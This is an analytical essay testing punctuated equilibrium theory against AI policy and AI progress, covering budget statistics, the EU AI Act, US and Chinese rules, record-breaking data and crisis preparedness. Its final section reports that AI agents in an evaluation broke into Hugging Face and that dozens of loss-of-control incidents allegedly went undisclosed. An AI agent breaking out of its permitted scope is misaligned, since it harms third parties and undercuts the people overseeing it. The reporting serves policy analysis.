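Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the annual percentage change, after inflation, in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003, which gives at most 3,360 changes. If these followed a normal curve, about nine would lie more than three standard deviations from the average, and almost certainly none more than five. The actual distribution had more very small and very large changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a normal curve. The difference was large even when the researchers left out the most extreme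 5% of values in fitting the curve. Other researchers found the same pattern in Texas school districts and in the national budgets of Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues compared budgets across European and North American democracies in "A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets" (2009). They found punctuated budgets in presidential and parliamentary systems and at different levels of government. In most countries, increases were more punctuated than cuts. According to Beyer and colleagues' summary, all the budgets were severely punctuated, and the degree varied with how hard each country's institutions make it to reach a decision.

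The "law" in the title was a power law, in which the frequency of changes falls as a fixed power of their size. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but several other long-tailed distributions look nearly straight too. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020), Fatke, Breunig and Jones warned against relying on such plots. Breunig and Jones had both worked on the 2009 study, so they were partly correcting their own method. The claim that the changes follow one exact mathematical form depends on that method, but the finding that the distribution has long tails does not.

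A more basic criticism is that the cause of long tails cannot be inferred from the tails alone. In a hypothetical set of 100 programs, each program's budget changes follow a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 2% for 90 programs and 20% for the other ten. When the changes are pooled, about 3% lie more than three standard deviations from the average, roughly twelve times as many as a single normal curve allows. Yet no program has gone through stasis followed by a burst; the long tails arise because some programs are more volatile than others.

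The best reply is that PET also predicts where the tails should be longest. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) compared 15 American datasets, from inputs such as election results and stock returns, through congressional hearings, to outputs such as laws and budgets. Changes were more punctuated where collective action was harder. A later comparison of the United States, Belgium and Denmark found the same pattern in each country. A mixture of calm and volatile programs would not by itself produce this ordering. A weaker reply comes from *From There to Here* (2012), in which Jones and Baumgartner argue that the research a theory stimulates is more important than whether it is right. PET has stimulated research (one review counted 303 related publications), but a mistaken theory can do that too.

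### The European Union's AI Act

Little published research seems to have tested PET on AI policy. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on AI governance, lists a chapter on PET in its references, and *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) cites the 1993 book as a source for one of several theories of policy change. These citations don't test the theory, and the idea that ChatGPT "punctuated" AI policy comes, for now, mostly from commentary. The history of the laws is a better guide to whether the theory fits.

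The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal followed the model of product-safety law, so the rules for a system depended on its intended use. It would have banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required that users be told when they were talking to a chatbot. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, was among those who pointed out the gap in 2021. That November, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, mentioned general-purpose systems, but mainly to exempt them. By mid-2022, Council drafts had begun to set requirements for them.

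OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the Council of the European Union adopted its position on the AI Act on December 6. The position already contained provisions on general-purpose AI, but six days was too short for ChatGPT to have prompted them. ChatGPT did influence the later stages. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position with specific duties for "foundation models", the large models that products like ChatGPT run on. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, preferring codes of conduct, but the negotiators agreed on binding rules in December 2023.

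Under the final act, which entered into force in August 2024, developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

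ChatGPT therefore changed an important part of a law that was already in progress. The prohibitions, the high-risk category and the basic design all date from 2021, and the Commission had been working toward the law since its AI strategy of 2018. Over that period, the act looks more like the result of six years' work, with a burst of attention near the end, than like a sudden break.

The act's later history also bears on an objection to PET that Cairney reports from the political scientist Peter John. Policy keeps changing after a law is passed because the people who carry it out make their own choices, so a large change on paper may not be a large change in practice. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products until August 2028.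 The amendments of 2026 grew out of that proposal. The date of the burst therefore depends on whether it is measured by when the act passed or by when companies had to change what they do.

### American bills and American laws

In the United States, attention to AI jumped much more than binding law did. State legislators introduced about 190 AI bills in 2023, nearly 700 in 2024 and more than 1,000 in 2025. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, or at most one for every ten bills. Many of these measures set up study groups, govern the state's own use of AI or deal with a single problem such as sexual deepfakes.

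Few state laws impose broad duties on companies that develop or use AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, but the legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

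Under punctuated equilibrium theory (PET), we would expect this gap between bills introduced and bills passed. A legislator can easily introduce a bill, but passing one requires majorities in committees and usually two chambers, as well as a governor's signature. But most bills on any subject fail, so the gap is evidence of friction in lawmaking generally, not of anything specific to AI. A proper test would compare year-to-year changes in AI bills and laws with those in other fields over several decades, and legislatures haven't been working on AI for that long.

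Congress has passed no broad AI statute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. In PET, a burst leaves behind institutions that last after attention fades. An executive order is unlikely to be such an institution, because the next president can revoke it.

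The efforts to override state law fit the theory better. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Here the opponents of regulation are the ones looking for a friendlier venue. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a similar case in European immigration policy. When immigrants' rights groups won in national courts, their opponents took the issue to the EU and weakened the effect of those victories.

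### China as a comparison

China's central government faces fewer institutional hurdles, and it issued binding rules sooner. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and rules on synthetic media in January 2023. A draft on generative AI appeared in April 2023, and a milder final version took effect that August, a year before the EU's act entered into force. The first two sets of rules were complete before ChatGPT appeared, so in China, too, its release sped up rulemaking that was already under way.

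Chang and colleagues offer a systematic way to study such sequences. They compare an earlier Chinese policy directive with a later one to determine whether both concern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses it. They trained a language model on 1,000 expert-labeled pairs, then applied the method to China's AI policy from 1980 to 2024. The method can detect changes that official language obscures. When China lifted its Zero-COVID restrictions in late 2022, for example, the government presented this as a matter of economic growth and social stability, not as a reversal on public health.

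The method doesn't measure how large a change is, however, and the 1,000 pairs can't be used to estimate how common each kind of change is, because the researchers deliberately included extra examples of the rare ones. PET is a claim about both quantities. In the 20 cases where both expert coders thought that a directive continued, broadened or narrowed an earlier one, they agreed on which of the three only seven times. Budget researchers don't have this problem because they can measure each change as a percentage. AI regulation has no comparable unit, and counting laws gives a law that sets up a study group the same weight as the EU's AI Act.

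### A broken monopoly, a new issue or an open window

PET was built to explain how policy monopolies collapse, and it is hard to find one in AI policy before 2022. A policy monopoly needs an identifiable institution responsible for making policy, but responsibility for AI was scattered among agencies that dealt with privacy, product safety, defense and trade. No body had anything like the control that the Atomic Energy Commission and its congressional allies once had over nuclear power. The absence of regulation did not give technology companies a policy monopoly either, because they were not responsible for making policy. One could argue that they held an informal one, supported by the image of AI as a source of innovation that government should not hinder, which was influential, especially in Washington.

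AI looks more like a new issue, which PET also covers. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish a "wave of enthusiasm", during which governments and industry set up institutions to promote a promising technology, from a "wave of criticism", which can destroy a policy monopoly. Nuclear power went through a wave of enthusiasm in the 1950s and a wave of criticism in the 1970s. AI is going through both at nearly the same time, as governments compete to attract data centers while they debate safety rules. If PET is a guide, the institutions created in this period will matter more than the number of bills, because they will determine who controls the issue once public attention has moved on.

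An older theory, by the political scientist John Kingdon, may explain the timing better. It describes policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems that attract attention, solutions that specialists have been developing for years, and a political mood that is receptive or not. Major change is possible when the three come together in a brief "policy window". Daniel Schiff applied this theory to the US federal agenda for AI in a 2023 article. Cairney explains that Kingdon's solutions have to be "softened up" over a long period until insiders accept them, whereas in PET a rush of attention can let radically new ideas bypass those insiders.

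The EU's history supports Kingdon on this point. When ChatGPT drew attention to the problem, the Commission's draft was ready, critics had been proposing rules for general-purpose models since 2021, and the Parliament and the Council were already working on the text. ChatGPT drew the same attention in Washington, but no agreed solution was ready and, after the 2024 election, there was little political interest in one.

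Kingdon's account has its own weakness, since anyone can explain the absence of a law afterward by saying that the streams failed to meet. It is also less helpful than PET's idea of friction in explaining why bills multiplied so much faster than serious duties. The two theories are largely complementary. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that PET is still vague about what makes attention shift, and that its proponents mostly rely on Kingdon's windows to fill the gap.

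## What the analogy predicts and how the predictions have fared

A theory of long stasis and short bursts can predict the distribution of changes, meaning how many will be tiny and how many huge. It can also predict when the next large change will come, or its size and direction, but a theory can succeed at the first task without succeeding at the second. Similarly, an insurer may know roughly how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones or when. Most of the research on AI, technology and policy offers knowledge of the distribution, although readers often want to know when the next large change will come.

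### How long records take to fall

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on distribution. Yin and Wang collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, data-science contests and Formula 1 racing. The AI data cover 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. They counted an attempt as a record if it beat every earlier attempt at the same task, and measured the waits between records in attempts, not years.

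In all nine domains, most records came in clusters, separated by a few very long waits that took up most of the attempts. Records also became rarer over time, but less quickly than if every attempt were a random draw from the same pool. With random draws, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 would add only about two records, whereas a constant chance of setting a record would multiply the number by ten. A long wait since the last record tended to mean a long wait for the next one.

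Yin and Wang reproduce these patterns with a model in which a solution has many components, each with its own score. A radical attempt replaces all the components at random, while an incremental attempt keeps the best solution so far and replaces one component. Once a replacement succeeds, the search moves on to the next component. That component is easier to improve because nobody has refined it yet, so one record makes another likely to follow soon.

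Suppose there have been n attempts so far, Q of them since the last record. The chance that the next record takes at least w more attempts is roughly:

P(W ≥ w) ≈ 1/(w/n + 1) × 1/(w/Q + 1)

The first factor is for radical attempts and the second for incremental ones. The second can also be written as Q/(Q + w), which is the chance that the best of Q + w random draws is among the first Q, so that none of the later draws beats it. This is because the best draw is equally likely to come at any point.

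After 1,000 attempts, with the last record 10 attempts ago and w = 10, the factors are 0.99 and 0.5, so the chance of a record within about ten attempts is about 50%. If the last record came 200 attempts ago, the second factor rises to 0.95 and the chance drops to 6%.

| Attempts since the last record | Chance of a record within about ten more | Further attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
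| 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 50 | 17% | 46 |
| 200 | 6% | 148 |

This contradicts the idea that pressure builds during a quiet period until a jump is due. Baumgartner and colleagues apply that idea to policy when they compare punctuations to earthquakes, which release strain accumulated over a long time. It makes sense for a law that stays the same while the need for change grows, but no similar need builds up while an AI benchmark record stands. A record that has survived 200 attempts to beat it is probably a good one, so a long lull is a reason to expect the lull to continue.

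The model counts attempts, however, so a lull may end sooner in calendar time if researchers start making ten times as many attempts a month. Part of the link between past and future waits could also come from pooling easy tasks, where all waits are short, with hard ones, where all are long. The model also counts a record that improves a score by 0.1% the same as one that doubles it, so Yin and Wang provide a distribution of waits and some odds on timing, but no estimate of the size of the next advance.

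They do predict that records should come faster when everyone can see the best solution, because everyone can then make incremental improvements to it. Yin and Wang tested this on 19 programming contests. The early contests were fully open, while later ones hid all solutions for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length. Records also came faster once a contest opened up on the third day, even though they usually become rarer as a contest goes on.

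In closed contests, where contestants can't see the leading solution, the model gives the current record holder a growing advantage. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the holder's chance of setting a new record should fall by half, while everyone else's should fall to a hundredth of its earlier level. Data-science contests showed a similar divergence. Yin and Wang suggest the same may apply to AI companies that keep their best models private, but they have not tested this. Unlike the contestants, companies can hire each other's staff and study each other's products.

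### An attempt to forecast advances

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, published in October 2026, tests timing more directly, using 1.74 million product records for electronic components. It does not cover AI models. It counts a year as an advance if the best available performance improves by more than about 26%, and an unbroken run of such years as an episode. In 29 closely studied capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes lasted a single year.

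The brevity of these episodes is only weak evidence of bursts, because large advances are rare, and rare events seldom happen two years running even if they occur at random. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, 11% of yearly observations (270 of 2,449) were advances. If every year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, about 89% of episodes would last one year, more than the 78% in the smaller sample. The comparison is rough because the samples differ.

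The study then tested whether two models could predict the advances. A simple model used four facts about a capability's past, such as how recently it had last advanced. A second model added twenty market indicators, including competition between manufacturers and the number of products on sale. Each model used only data from earlier years to predict advances in the next one, for 19 test years from 2005 to 2023.

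The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with an advance above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The twenty extra indicators lowered the average AUC by 0.042 and made the ranking worse in 15 of the 19 years. They also made the model overconfident. When it predicted a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time.

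One likely reason is overfitting. The earliest models used 24 variables and as few as 55 observations, so they could easily have fit coincidences in the data. The data also lacked prices and sales, which might have been more informative. Advances may still be predictable, but the failure shows that researchers can describe a punctuated pattern in detail, with a great deal of data, and be unable to predict where the next advance will come.

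The same study tested whether an advance becomes more likely as time passes without one. The estimated odds fell by about 9% for each extra year, but this could be due to chance, especially after the researchers allowed for slow changes in the overall rate of advances. Neither this study nor Yin and Wang's supports the idea that a breakthrough can be overdue.

### Eras of AI

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) divides the history of AI since 1943 into five eras. The latest began in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper splits this era into four epochs, with boundaries at GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. It describes the scheme as retrospective and the boundaries as matters of judgment.

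To make the scheme predictive, the paper proposes that a punctuation occurs when entropy rises faster than some critical rate. Entropy here measures how evenly use is spread across different AI systems and settings. It is zero if one system has all the use and 2.3 if ten systems have equal shares. The paper describes this test as an early-warning system and states that ChatGPT's release far exceeded the critical rate, but it neither sets the rate nor calculates the entropy for any date.

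The criterion would also exclude some obvious upheavals. Suppose ten systems each have 10% of usage, and then one takes 91% and leaves 1% to each of the others. Entropy drops from 2.3 to 0.5, so this would not count as a punctuation under the criterion, even though one product has taken over the market.

The paper's main numerical evidence is the change of slope in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in April 2024. The change did not follow a period of stasis, and it came five months before the nearest epoch boundary. The paper treats it as a precursor to the main event. If an acceleration can support the theory whether it comes at a boundary or well before one, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

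The paper suggests that a new epoch of self-directed AI will begin in "~2026–2030?", a range that starts in the year of publication. It predicts that this era will come sooner than past intervals would suggest. One reason it gives is that the gap between GPT-3 and o1 was less than half the gap between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, and the transformer, but those gaps are about four years and five years. The paper also predicts that the next transition will come from well-coordinated groups of specialized models rather than a larger single model. This prediction is more useful because it specifies a direction and could turn out to be wrong.

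Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, counted 125 named AI designs that appeared between 2012 and 2024, with peaks of 16 in 2017 and 19 in 2021. Spiro measured the unevenness of the yearly counts by their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which was 0.53. This is lower than the 0.79 for early trilobites and the 2.19 for mammals after the dinosaurs died out, so the AI designs appeared more evenly than either group of animals. Spiro mistakenly places 0.53 between the two animal figures and therefore considers it consistent with punctuated equilibrium.

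Even a figure between the two would not have proved much. If the number of new designs had risen by one a year, from 1 in 2012 to 13 in 2024, the coefficient would also have been 0.53. The measure doesn't depend on the order of the years, so it can't distinguish bursts from steady growth.

Spiro does clearly predict that new designs should become rarer and that any later burst should be smaller than those of 2017 and 2021, because the cumulative count fits an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 142 designs. A year with 20 new designs would refute this, provided that researchers counted designs by the same rules. The prediction concerns only the variety of designs, and AI could become much more capable without any new ones.

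### What the policy theory can forecast

Baumgartner and colleagues, the political scientists behind PET, expect some policy to be going through a punctuation almost all the time, and the size of changes to be related to how often they occur. But they write that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". Forecasts that extend the present trend will do well until a burst arrives, and then fail.

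A theory can be informative about a government's programs as a group but nearly useless for predicting what happens to any one of them. If a government has 60 programs, each with an independent 2% chance of a major change in any year, there is a 70% chance that at least one will change that year. But the average wait for a major change in a particular program is 50 years.

*Policy Punctuations*, an undated draft chapter on Baumgartner's website, says that predicting particular events and the responses to them is "probably a fool's errand". It reports that the largest shifts in US budgets did not follow outside events in any simple way, because presidents and party leaders could amplify some events and not others through their arguments. Besides friction, it describes cascades, in which people copy one another, so a trivial event can set off a huge response. A cascade need not follow a long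 build-up of pressure, so it has very different implications from friction for when large changes happen.

*Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Hegelich, Fraune and Knollmann, 2015) used data on congressional and presidential attention to predict particular shifts in the US budget for nuclear energy research. The paper reports success and presents it as a proof of concept for one policy area. But because the method relies on attention data, a long-range forecast would still require predicting when attention will shift.

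### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people who want stricter AI rules have drawn practical advice from PET. They hope for, or at least expect, a "warning shot", a smaller accident that alerts the public to a larger danger. If policy changes in bursts, they argue, advocates should have proposals ready, protect their credibility and get to know officials before a burst begins.

Other campaigners reply that unless people already understand the risk, they may blame a disaster on something other than AI and lose interest before investigators find the real cause. These campaigners also find it callous to hope for a disaster, and think advocates should focus on persuading people now.

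Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, adds that the right kind of shock may never come. Safeguards may prevent small harms but not a large attack by a determined group. Near misses rarely make headlines, and jobs may disappear too gradually to cause sudden alarm. A cyberattack that relied on AI may look like any other and lead to better firewalls instead of rules for AI. The first shock might also concern a lesser problem, such as deepfakes. Leicht thinks this would matter a great deal, because politicians form their positions during the first shock and are harder to sway later.

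These objections are convincing against waiting for a burst but much weaker against preparing for one. PET doesn't support waiting either, since it can't be used to predict when a burst will come or whom it will favor. Drafting a law takes little effort compared with what the law could achieve in a crisis, and the EU could act on general-purpose AI after ChatGPT partly because it already had a draft. Leicht also favors preparation, including alliances with groups that might suddenly become influential, such as unions, and better ways to trace harms to AI.

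*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, makes the fullest case for preparing for a crisis. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules on AI nearly impossible in normal times, but that a crisis might change this. It recommends drafting treaties in advance, giving government AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, and setting up private channels between rival governments.

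The report's best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it was spreading, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in those rules, which is why the report also warns governments against being shut out of the negotiations.

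In 2017, WannaCry, a malicious program that locked users out of their files, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response with private companies, and the attack led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. The third case, the Covid-19 pandemic, mainly illustrates the risks of improvised responses.

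The cases make it plausible that existing institutions help, but they can't show how often a crisis leads to lasting rules, because the report does not compare them with similar shocks after which nothing changed. The financial crisis may also be a poor guide to AI. An accident at one company would not hurt every major power equally, so governments would have less reason to cooperate.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

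In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report in August, California's attorney general announced an investigation in September, and the state sued on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company obstructed the inquiry. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

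Several of Leicht's fears did not come true. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, and the incident concerned control over AI agents, one of the main worries of AI safety advocates. The direct harm was modest (the intruders reached five customer datasets), but it prompted a major lawsuit.

The response also fits the Chatham House argument that crises work through existing institutions. California relied on its Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. The court orders California wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices, therefore matter more than the fines.

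But a lawsuit is not yet a policy punctuation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in that November's midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such legislation would still need President Trump's signature.

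If Congress passes such a law, it will be hard to tell how much the break-in contributed and how much the election did. PET could also fit either outcome, since a new law would count as a burst and the lack of one as friction. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to choose a criterion in advance, such as whether Congress gives an agency the power to inspect AI companies' safety tests by the end of 2028. They would then have to compare AI with other issues that attracted as much attention, including those on which Congress did nothing.
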